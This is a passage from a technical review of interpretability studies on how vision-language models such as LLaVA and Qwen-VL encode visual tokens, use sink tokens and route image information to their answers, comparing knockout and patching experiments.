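Neo and colleagues tested both possibilities in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing chosen visual tokens with an average token. They used MSCOCO photographs with a fairly small object that the model identified correctly, but not when noise covered it. This excluded objects the model could guess from the rest of the scene. They then asked the model to describe the image, asked whether the object was there, and, for 100 photographs, asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong.

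| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Over the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Over the object and up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Greatest estimated influence on "yes" | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large norm | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

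LLaVA-1.5 evidently gets most of its information about an object from the part of the image the object occupies, and it can name the object without the high-norm tokens. The adjacent tokens also hold some of this information. Replacing them as well more than doubled the damage, and the drop of over 70% that Neo and colleagues report in their summary was reached only this way. Even with 60 tokens replaced, about a quarter of the descriptions still mentioned the object. Since the model had failed when noise covered the object, some of the information had probably spread beyond the replaced tokens.

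The figures for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so the sample was probably only about 40 photographs. The pattern is still credible because it also appeared in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, where removing the object's tokens and their neighbours spoiled 83% to 96% of the answers.

This is consistent with the scatter-plot result. A model may need only the information in and around an object's patches to name a bed or a dog, but it needs information from all over the plot to find the mean of 16 points.

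### Reading visual tokens as words

The replacement experiment shows where the information is but not what form it takes, so Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to each visual token of LLaVA-1.5. In 170 photographs with a larger object, they checked whether the top-scoring word was the object's name. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the tokens over the object gave the right name. That layer was on average about layer 26 of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was only 6.5%, again late in the network.

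Some of the words were more specific than the object's name. Tokens over a patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross". In a picture of apples, tokens over the background gave numbers that could have been a count. After those tokens were replaced, the model's description did not change and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. Neo and colleagues therefore suspect that the language model produces the numbers itself rather than reading them from the image.

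It was surprising that the lens worked, because LLaVA is never trained to predict the next word from a visual token. Neo and colleagues concluded that the language model gradually refines visual tokens towards words. However, the depth at which words appear varies a good deal. In examples from Veikherman and colleagues, the lens gave nothing useful for tokens over a plate until the middle layers, where it gave "plate", "white" and "round". For tokens over a hat and a bowl, it gave the right names from the earliest layers.

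Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the logit lens makes visual tokens look less readable than they are. It compares every hidden state with the output layer, even when the hidden state comes from the start of the network. Their method compares it with the hidden states of words in real sentences:

1. Run about three million image captions through the language model and save the hidden states of their words at eight layers.
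2. Run the VLM on an image and take the hidden state h of a visual token at any layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with every saved hidden state r, which depends on the directions of the two vectors and not on their lengths: similarity(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖).
4. Return the words with the highest similarity, along with the captions they came from.

A token over a church tower might match the word "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". The match can come from any of the eight layers, regardless of which layer the visual token came from.

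Krojer and colleagues tested 15 VLMs, nine of which they built themselves by training only a connector between existing encoders and language models. They counted a visual token as readable if GPT-5 judged that any of its five best-matching words fitted the image. Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens readable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a lens that uses the language model's input word vectors. In the nine models they built, LatentLens made most visual tokens readable at every layer, including the input, while the logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers. Among existing models, the readable share ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to about a third for two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

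One reason the readings differ so much is that the output layer is trained to predict the next word, so the logit lens can return what would follow a token's content instead of the content itself. When an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" for the visual token covering that word, while the logit lens returned "potato".

The other reason is that the output layer is a poor match for visual tokens at the input. Krojer and colleagues found that these tokens resemble the hidden states of words in the middle of the network more than the vectors that the language model looks up for words. The closest match is often at layer 8 or 16, where the model has already combined each word with its context. The rise with depth that Neo and colleagues found may therefore show visual tokens moving closer to the format of the output, with much of their content present from the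 start.

The 68% rests on a loose criterion, though. GPT-5 judged the words against the token's own patch and the eight around it, and also accepted words for related ideas or for something elsewhere in the image. A token over the lamp would count as readable if it gave "street", which doesn't help with the colour. Krojer and colleagues' figures also can't be compared directly with Neo and colleagues' 23.7%, which counted only the exact name of the object. A stricter criterion gives much lower figures even without the logit lens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens with the input vectors for words and looked for the annotated name among the best matches. About 2% of the tokens over an object had it at the input, and about 10% from the seventh layer on. Krojer and colleagues judged the logit lens by the same loose criterion as their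 own method, so the gap between the two lenses is real. They did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

A single token can hold more than one property. Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit inside one patch and asked a model what they were, what colour they had and how many there were. The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of those it also got the colour and number right. But accuracy on colour fell sharply when a written character had a different colour from its background, and the wrong answers tended to name the background colour. The test had only 70 images, but the same kind of error could lead a model to call a small red lamp green when it is in front of a green tree.

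### What the language model's layers add

If visual tokens are already readable at the input, the language model may not need to change them much, and several results suggest that it doesn't. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the norms of visual tokens, which are much larger than those of text tokens. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. In an invented example, an update of length 5 at right angles to the original vector turns a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 3 degrees.

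When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual tokens to a hundredth of their size, the early layers changed them about as much as they change text, and the model understood images less well. This doesn't prove that the early layers are harmful, because the model had never received such small visual tokens in training. In a more convincing experiment, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the visual tokens skip the early layers and enter the language model at a later one. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, slightly above the ordinary model's 52.7, but fell to 51.3 when they entered at layer 10.

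Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, found something similar without retraining. They replaced the visual tokens at one layer of a model with the same tokens as they were at an earlier layer. The captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. Doing the same with text tokens made the captions steadily worse as the distance between the layers grew.

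Replacing visual tokens with older versions is very different from removing them. When Ghosh and colleagues deleted all visual tokens after a chosen layer, a fairly early cut did little harm to one-word answers, but captions got much worse unless the tokens stayed until late in the network. This makes sense because a model needs visual information repeatedly while it writes a caption. The later layers can therefore depend on the visual tokens while doing little to change them.

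Similarity in meaning is also a coarse measure, because a caption can keep most of its meaning even if the colour of the traffic light changes. The language model's processing matters more on tasks that require precise locations. Fan and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B whose visual tokens receive no information from one another through attention inside the language model. Its scores on general questions did not change, but its score for locating a described object fell from 54.0 to 37.2.

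Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, measured such spatial information layer by layer. They studied the visual tokens' value vectors, which attention passes on to the text. They used these vectors, with little or no training, for six tasks, including outlining an object and finding the same part of an animal in two photographs. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, performance at outlining objects rose gradually, peaked around layers 14 and 15, and then fell steeply. Performance at matching points between images improved mainly in layers 7 to 10 and then declined. Two other models showed the same pattern.

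The best value vectors did better than the connector's output on all six tasks. The gain was small for some tasks (from 24.2 to 26.2 for outlining objects after five examples) and larger for others (from 36.9 to 46.1 for matching points between photographs). Some of this advantage comes from picking the best result among all heads and layers. On three of the six tasks, the original encoder, without the VLM's training, did better than the value vectors.

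The later fall in the value vectors doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states lose the information. Each layer uses its own matrix to compute value vectors from the hidden state, and the matrices in later layers may pass on less spatial detail. That would fit Ghosh and colleagues' finding that old and new visual tokens are nearly interchangeable.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and versions. Models whose value vectors were better for outlining objects scored higher on two benchmarks of visual perception, CV-Bench and BLINK. This fits the idea that the answers depend on the quality of the visual tokens, but newer and larger models could have improved at both for separate reasons.

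### Sink tokens

A few visual tokens, called sinks, receive a large share of attention whatever the question. Text-only language models have sinks too, usually at the very start of the text. In those models, sinks seem to let attention heads put weight where it does no harm, since attention weights must add up to one.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, distinguish two kinds of visual sink in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some are the high-norm vectors of the vision encoder, typically three to five per image. The others start as ordinary tokens and become sinks inside the language model. The two kinds have extreme values in different dimensions of the hidden state. Across 1,000 pairs of images and questions, each encoder sink received on average 1.13% of the attention from the words of the answer, each language-model sink 1.27%, and each other visual token 0.15%.

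Luo and colleagues argue that encoder sinks hold a useful summary of the image. When they passed single visual tokens through the language model in isolation, sinks from photographs of cats produced words related to "cat" far more often than other tokens did. When the model answered questions using only the sinks, it did well on simple images with questions about the whole picture, but on crowded images with questions about details it did better using only the other tokens. Part of the sinks' success may not depend on the image, since the questions included school science and mathematics problems, which can often be answered from the text alone.

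Fan and colleagues disagree, concluding that the sinks are placeholders. They averaged the encoder sinks in each of 1,000 images, and the averages were almost the same across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Removing all sinks, of both kinds, barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score, from 52.7 to 52.8. They also identified a larger group of "dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, that are nearly the same in every image and receive little attention. Removing these raised the average score to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. By their count, only about 60% of visual tokens carry information specific to the image.

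The two findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still hold some distinct content. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 100 and each has its own component of length 10, with all three components perpendicular, their similarity is 10,000 / 10,100, or about 0.99. The sinks could therefore contain a rough summary that is enough for easy questions, yet be unnecessary because the other tokens hold the same information. Fan and colleagues' result shows that removing the sinks causes no measurable loss in LLaVA-1.5.

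In newer models, sinks can take up most of the attention on the image. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten models on questions about small details in large photographs. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question asked about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens took 66% of the attention on the image at the layer where sinks were strongest.

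The language model seems to determine whether there are visual sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in one and 24% in the other. In every model with visual sinks, the sinks' key vectors pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's. When the researchers gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key vector, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

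Zhang, Martin and colleagues then removed that direction from the sinks' key vectors. In four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention returned to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The sinks had little effect because their value vectors were small. The sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of what attention passed on.

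Before the edit, the brightest spot in the attention map was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 47% of images for Qwen3-VL-8B and 72% for InternVL3.5-8B, although the object received no more attention than before. For these models, an unedited map is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image matter. The choice of layer also matters. *SAGE* (2026) reports that early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the regions that middle layers attend to change with the prompt.

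Sinks are not harmless in every model. In Gemma-4, most layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of the text and image before it, so the text sink is often out of reach. A few visual tokens with value vectors of ordinary size take its place, and the edit noticeably changed the model's output. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found another exception in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. In the last ten layers, they blocked text from attending to visual tokens in heads whose key vectors hardly varied between images. The POPE score rose from 78.1 to 81.2, so what those heads passed on had been lowering the score somewhat. Blocking such keys in early layers made the model much worse.

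### When the question comes before the image

All of this applies to prompts in which the image comes before the user's question. When the question comes first, the contents of the visual tokens can depend on it.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They used images of a few coloured shapes and prompts such as "What shapes are above the green square?" A probe on the visual tokens over a shape could predict whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. With no text before the image, or with only a plain description of the shapes, the probe stayed at chance in every layer, so the information it detected came from the question.

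The researchers then computed the average difference between a shape's hidden states when it was the target of the question and when it was not. Adding this difference to another shape made the model treat that shape as a target too. For example, if an image had one green shape and they added the difference to a blue cross, the model could answer "2" when asked how many green shapes there were. This worked about 60% of the time for counting questions and almost always for yes/no and spatial questions, while random changes of the same size did worse. The difference computed from coloured shapes also worked on photographs. The models therefore appear to have and use a general way of marking an object as relevant.

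In later layers, a prompt to focus on shape also strengthened the part of the hidden state that encodes shape, and a prompt to focus on colour did the same for colour. To test whether this affected the model's answers, Song and colleagues froze the hidden states of the target's visual tokens from a chosen layer onward. The model became less confident in the right colour or shape, even when the freeze began in the last few layers. This is weaker evidence than the marker experiment, because freezing stops every later change to those tokens, including changes unrelated to the property in the question.

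If a question about the colour of a traffic light comes before the photograph, the model could mark the tokens over the lamp as relevant and strengthen their colour information. The benefit may be small in practice. Liu, Kamath and colleagues put helpful text before the image and measured how well the value vectors could outline objects. A caption raised the score for finding a described object from 64.8 to 65.3. For motorway scenes at night, a sentence naming the time and place raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence left it almost unchanged at 63.2, and a sentence that wrongly described a city street by day lowered it to 62.1.

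## By what route does visual information reach the answer?

Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the traffic light?" To answer "red", it has to get the colour from the visual tokens to the last token, and there are two main routes. On the direct route, the last token attends to the visual tokens and takes the colour from them. On the text-mediated route, the tokens of the question (the query tokens) take up the colour first, and the last token gets it from them. If an answer depends on the text-mediated route, making the last token attend more to the image may do little to correct errors.

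Three groups of researchers studied the question with attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens, and came to different conclusions.

### Three knockout studies

Neo and colleagues favour the direct route. They asked LLaVA-1.5 100 open questions about objects in photographs and blocked the last token from attending to the visual tokens over the object and right next to it. Blocking this attention in the first ten layers made no difference. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of the original level, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. When they instead blocked attention to all the other visual tokens, performance fell to 88% if the block was in the first ten layers and changed little if it was later. They concluded that the last token takes some context from the rest of the image in the early layers, then takes information about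 the object from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers.

They also tested a suggestion by Basu and colleagues that the model first summarises the image in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking that row from attending to the other visual tokens changed nothing. Two thirds of the performance survived without the direct connection to the object, but they never blocked the query tokens from attending to the image, so the experiment cannot show whether the text-mediated route was responsible.

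Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), found almost the opposite. They used six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They blocked connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they found this sequence:

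1. In layers 0 to 4, the query tokens take up information from the whole image. Blocking this lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% on average.
2. Around layer 10, the query tokens take up information from the objects that the question is about. Blocking this lowered the probability by about 21% for four types of question and by less for the other two.
3. In the middle layers, the last token takes up information from the query tokens. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to about 30%, depending on the type of question.

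Blocking the last token from attending to the visual tokens had almost no effect. The one slight exception was a type of open question, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Under the logit lens, the right answer appeared at the last token about halfway through the network, just after the query tokens had finished taking in visual information. The answer was in lower case at first, and later layers mostly replaced it with the capitalised form.

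The early transfer is described as "general" information because of which patches it came from. Patches outside the relevant objects accounted for most of the drop in layers 0 to 4, and patches over the relevant objects for most of the drop around layer 10. The patches' locations don't show what information the early layers transferred. The outside patches are also likely to include sink tokens, and Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that blocking early-layer keys that hardly varied between images made LLaVA-OneVision 7B much worse. Some of the 60% may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than depriving it of visual information.

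Kaduri and colleagues studied descriptions instead of short answers. They prompted InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs from MSCOCO. GPT-4 then listed the objects in the descriptions the model wrote with and without knockout, and an F1 score measured how well the two lists agreed. Because the matching is imprecise, the score is only about 0.8 even when a knockout has almost no effect.

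When the generated words could not attend to the image, F1 was 0.4. The model still named the main objects, which it could only have got through the query tokens, but it lost details. In one description, it mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel the pigeon was on. In another, it described an officer's white cap as black, so the knockout also caused a hallucination. When the query tokens could not attend to the image but the generated words could, F1 was 0.

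Kaduri and colleagues concluded that the query tokens act as a description of the whole image. The score of 0.4 supports this well. The score of 0 is harder to interpret, because in their examples the model apologised and wrote that it could not describe images, rather than writing a poor description. The model may decline the task if nothing in the query tokens indicates that there is an image, even if the generated words could have taken the content from the visual tokens. The score of 0 therefore shows that the query tokens have to attend to the image, but not that the content of the description passes through them.

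Most of the visual information reached the text in the middle layers. When Kaduri and colleagues let the text attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, about as high as the measure goes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20, about half the network.

### Giving the two routes conflicting information

Salazar and colleagues used a different method to find the normal route. They patched hidden states between runs on two matched images, so that the visual tokens held one answer and the query tokens another. They compared three tasks, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B:

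- recognition, such as "What is the person holding?"
- spatial relations, such as "Where is the cup in relation to the plate?"
- localization, such as "Where is the dog in the image?"

For each task they drew 400 simple images of coloured shapes on a white background, in pairs that differed only in the shape, its position or its relation to a second shape. They also used natural images. For relations and localization they mirrored each picture, which turns "left" into "right" and leaves the objects the same. For recognition they paired photographs from Neo and colleagues that showed different objects but went with the same question. They kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images.

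In the main experiment, they ran the model on one image and replaced the query tokens at every layer with those from a run on another image. The middle columns of the table show which image the answer then matched. In a separate knockout experiment, they blocked a connection in all layers, and the last three columns show the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and images | Answer matches visual tokens | Answer matches query tokens | Last token blocked from image | Query blocked from image | Last token blocked from query |
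|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 96.7% | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, shapes | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 8.6% | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, shapes | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, natural | 10.1% | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The model used the direct route to recognise objects and the text-mediated route for spatial relations. Patching one layer at a time led to the same conclusion. For recognition, the visual tokens influenced the answer until late in the network, and replacing the query tokens at any single layer had no effect. For relations, the visual tokens controlled the answer in the early layers, the query tokens in the middle layers and the last token at the end.

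For localization, the model used the direct route when the image was a single shape on a white background, but the text-mediated route when it was a natural image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded scene the model first has to find the object that the question names. This is plausible, but natural images differ from drawn shapes in many other ways, so adding more shapes to the drawings would be a better test. The explanation also does not fit LLaVA-1.5-7B, which used the text-mediated route even with a single shape.

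The prompt can change the route too. In the experiments in the table, the prompt asked for a single word. When it listed the possible answers instead ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), replacing the query tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer to a recognition question. Accuracy was about the same with both prompts, so the list had not made the task easier or harder. Rewording the question without adding a list did not change the main route for any task. The list may cause the switch by giving the query tokens words to compare with the image, but Salazar and colleagues did not test this.

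### Colour and position

Naming the colour of a traffic light is more like recognition than like judging a spatial relation, which suggests that the visual information would take the direct route. Salazar and colleagues did not test colours, but two other groups did.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patched nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used pictures of the same objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue banana, and in their normal colour. At one layer, they copied hidden states from the run on the normal picture into the run on the altered one and counted how often the answer changed to the normal colour, for example from "blue" to "yellow". Copying all tokens changed 60% to 84% of the answers, depending on the model. Copying only visual tokens changed 51% to 84%, and copying only text tokens changed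 at most 2%.

So at that layer, the colour was in the visual tokens but not in the query tokens. It had apparently not reached the last token either, because copying only that token changed at most 1% of the answers. The colour could still have passed through the query tokens in later layers. Patching the visual tokens also has a strong effect on spatial relations in the early layers, before the information moves to the query tokens.

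Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, provide better evidence for a direct lookup. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the one on a given side of another. Suppose that the right answer is "red", for the first square, and that the third square is blue. In a second run the squares have other colours, and the right answer is "black", for the third square. Cui and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time:

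| Layer of the copy | Answer in the first run | Content of the copied state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20 to 22 | Blue | The position (third square) |
| 23 to 27 | Black | The colour |

In layers 20 to 22, the copied state contained the square's position but not yet its colour, so the model answered with the colour of the third square in its own image. The last token therefore gets the position first, then the colour. The same pattern appeared with shapes and everyday objects, and in four other models.

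The simplest explanation is that the last token gets "blue" directly from the visual tokens, and Salazar and colleagues also read the result this way. Patching the last token does not show where "blue" came from, but the visual tokens hold all three colours. There was no particular reason for the query tokens to hold the third square's colour, because the question in the first run was about the red square.

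The position may have come by a different route than the colour. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that VLMs attach an object's location to the hidden state of the word that names it, which supports text mediation for spatial relations. In "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the word "dog" would carry the dog's position. If this also happens in Cui and colleagues' task, a single answer can depend on both routes. The query tokens would help pick out the right square, and the last token would then take its colour from the image.

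### Why blocking a route may not change the answer

When the direct route was blocked for recognition, Qwen3-VL-4B used the query tokens instead, which is why the knockout and patching columns of Salazar and colleagues' table seem to contradict each other. Knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, while patching between matched images shows which of two conflicting sources normally determines its answer. Rerouting in Qwen3-VL-4B made up for almost all of the loss, whereas backup components in text-only language models usually make up for only part of it.

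Knockout is more informative when it lowers accuracy. Blocking the query tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy on spatial relations in natural images by an average of 34.9 points across five datasets, with individual drops between 27 and 41 points. For these questions, the direct route was a poor substitute for the route through the query tokens.

If relations reach the last token through the query tokens, blocking the last token from the query should be just as harmful, but it lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may travel indirectly through special tokens they did not block, such as those that mark whose turn it is in the conversation. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes this more likely, since it reports that role-related tokens receive information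 from the text first and from the image afterwards. The model may also have switched to the direct route. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, blocking the same connection lowered the score by 38 points on one set of spatial relations.

Distinguishing what a model can do from what it normally does resolves much of the conflict between the earlier studies. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name objects, which normally involves the direct route. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues included questions about position and relations, and three of their six question types list the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Both features favour the text-mediated route in Salazar and colleagues' experiments. Even for questions that normally use the direct route, a knockout could have missed that route because the query tokens served as a backup.

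Some of the conflict remains, especially for LLaVA-1.5. When LLaVA-1.5-7B named drawn shapes, patching the query tokens did not change its answer, which suggests that the information took the direct route. Yet blocking the query tokens from the image lowered its accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image, while blocking the direct route lowered it by only half a point.

A possible explanation is that the query tokens pass on a signal that is the same for both images in a pair, such as the fact that an image is present. Patching between matched images cannot detect such a signal, because it only traces differences. Query tokens from a run on the wrong image would still provide the signal, but query tokens that had never attended to an image would not. This would also explain why InternVL2-76B apologised instead of describing the picture. A direct test would block the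 query tokens from attending to the image, then replace them with query tokens from a run on an unrelated image. If the model could name the shape again, it would have needed only the general signal.

Results also differ on how much the direct route matters for Neo and colleagues' photographs. When they blocked the last token from only the object and its surroundings, LLaVA-1.5's performance fell by a third. Using questions from the same collection, Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token from the whole image in Qwen3-VL-4B, and accuracy did not fall. The newer model may have a better backup in its query tokens.

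### Captions and written-out reasoning

The route is more complicated for a caption because the last token changes with every word. Each new word can attend to the image, the prompt and all the words before it.

Kaduri and colleagues examined how InternVL2-76B adds details to its image descriptions. They collected 231 details that disappeared when the generated words were blocked from attending to the image. They then checked where the intact model's middle layers attended as it produced the words for each detail. In almost 73% of cases, the strongest attention fell on the detail or within one visual token of it. This attention pattern would be weak evidence on its own, but blocking the direct route had already removed the same details.

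They also tested how much the query tokens store. After running the model on "describe the image", they kept only part of its hidden states and used them to answer new yes/no questions from a benchmark called MME:

| What the model could attend to | All ten topics | Colour | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 84.8% | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| The original query only | 61.0% | 46.7% | 73.5% |
| The original query and 5% of the visual tokens | 81.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

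The query tokens held a good deal of information about the kind of scene but no usable information about colour, where accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention recovered most of the loss. A request to describe the image does not call for the colour of one particular object, so this result is consistent with the finding that query tokens can hold the answer to a specific question.

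Measuring information flow over a long answer is difficult because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a knockout lowers each token's probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean:

change = (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L) × 100%

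Here p is the probability of the whole answer in an ordinary run, p̂ is its probability under knockout, and L is the number of tokens. In the example, the change is −5% regardless of the answer's length.

They applied the measure to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-11B-Vision, which has a cross-attention design. They blocked nine layers at a time, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues did. All three models moved visual information into the text in the early to middle layers. LLaVA did so in two separate ranges of layers, as in the earlier study. Llama did so once, starting at its first cross-attention layers, and Qwen did so once in the middle of the network.

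Blocking the last token's access to the image also did substantial damage after this transfer when the models wrote captions or answered questions about written text in a photograph. Both tasks need details that the earlier text may not contain, so the result agrees with Kaduri and colleagues' finding about details.

For questions about charts, the models first wrote out their reasoning step by step, using visual information throughout. Saporita and colleagues then gave the models the finished reasoning and measured only the final answer. Blocking the text's access to the image now had little effect in Qwen and Llama, so these two models took the answer almost entirely from what they had already written. LLaVA still depended on the image to some extent. A model that relies this heavily on its written reasoning has little chance of correcting a misread bar in its final answer, but Saporita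 and colleagues did not test this because they used only charts that the models had read correctly.

The measure also works for single words. In LLaVA's captions, blocking the text's access to the image lowered the probability of "near" by 55% but of "food" by only 1%. "Food" usually came in phrases such as "a plate of food", where the preceding words already predict it. A word can therefore name a visible thing and still depend mostly on the language prior, which is relevant to hallucination.

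A large drop is more ambiguous. In Llama's reasoning about charts, "examine" had the largest drop, 77%. Saporita and colleagues regard such words as visually grounded, meaning they depend on what the image shows. But a model could write "we must examine the chart" about any chart. The word may become less likely because the blocked model behaves as though it had no chart, much as InternVL2-76B apologised when its query tokens could not attend to the image.

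Saporita and colleagues also repeated the experiment on questions about written text that the models had answered wrongly. The pattern was the same as for right answers, and they concluded that the errors did not come from a breakdown in combining image and text. The route may have been intact, but knockout measures only how much an answer depends on a connection. It doesn't measure whether the information passing through is right, and a misread letter would take the same route as a correctly read one.

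### A single token as a gate

The models discussed so far use language models that were first trained on text alone. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on both images and text from the start and can also generate images. In all of these models, a special token marks the end of the image. It comes after the visual tokens and before the question, so it can attend to the whole image but not to the question.

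Serra and colleagues blocked all later text, including the last token, either from this end-of-image token or from the visual tokens before it. The table shows question-answering and captioning scores; higher is better.

| Model | Questions: intact | End token blocked | Visual tokens blocked | Captions: intact | End token blocked | Visual tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
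| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, losing the single end-of-image token did more harm than losing all the visual tokens. The same was true of Emu3 when it wrote captions, but losing the visual tokens did more harm when it answered questions. LLaVA-OneVision and the three other models built on pre-trained language models did not need the end-of-image token at all.

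Patching confirmed that the end token determines how the model identifies what is in the image. Serra and colleagues gave the models photographs of animals with the text "This animal is a" and replaced the end token's hidden state with one from a photograph of a different animal. At the layer where the patch worked best, the other animal became the more likely answer in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The patch had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

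They call this token a narrow gate. It amounts to a third route, in which a single token summarises the image before the model processes the question. Such a summary easily holds an animal's identity but may omit the colour of one traffic light in a busy street, which could be why both models still needed their visual tokens to answer questions.

The gate results from training rather than from the architecture. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the end token blocked, it learned to pass the information through the visual tokens, and its scores without the end token approached those of the intact model.

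The reason the gate develops is less clear. Serra and colleagues suspect a combination of three causes: training from scratch on images and text, learning to generate images, and an encoder that captures local detail rather than meaning. Generating images is not enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images and have no gate. The experiments cannot separate the other two causes, because they include only two natively trained families, both of which use the same kind of encoder. They did not include natively trained models whose encoders produce more meaningful, continuous vectors.

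### Untested tasks and model sizes

Salazar and colleagues repeated their main patching experiment on versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the preferred route for each task stayed the same. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 99% of the answers about spatial relations in natural images matched the query tokens. The only evidence from larger models is Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' colour patches at a single layer of a 72-billion-parameter model and Kaduri and colleagues' knockouts in a 76-billion-parameter model. None of these studies tested a model with more than 76 billion parameters or any of the leading closed models.

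The range of tasks is also narrow. Salazar and colleagues patched only the word that decides a short answer. The route did not change when they started the answer for the model with a phrase such as "The dog is located at the", but this only roughly approximates longer text. For whole captions, reading text in images and step-by-step reasoning, the evidence here comes from knockouts and attention maps, so it may reflect backup routes. Salazar and colleagues also kept only pairs of images that the model had answered correctly, so their results don't show whether wrong answers normally take the same routes.

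## Why are facts harder to recall from a picture than from a name?

A VLM can answer "What colour is the traffic light?" from the photograph alone. To answer "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?" about a photograph of the actor Robin Williams, it has to work out who he is, then recall a fact that it learned in training. VLMs often fail at this second kind of question even when they recognise the person and can recall the fact from the name.

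### Separating recognition from recall

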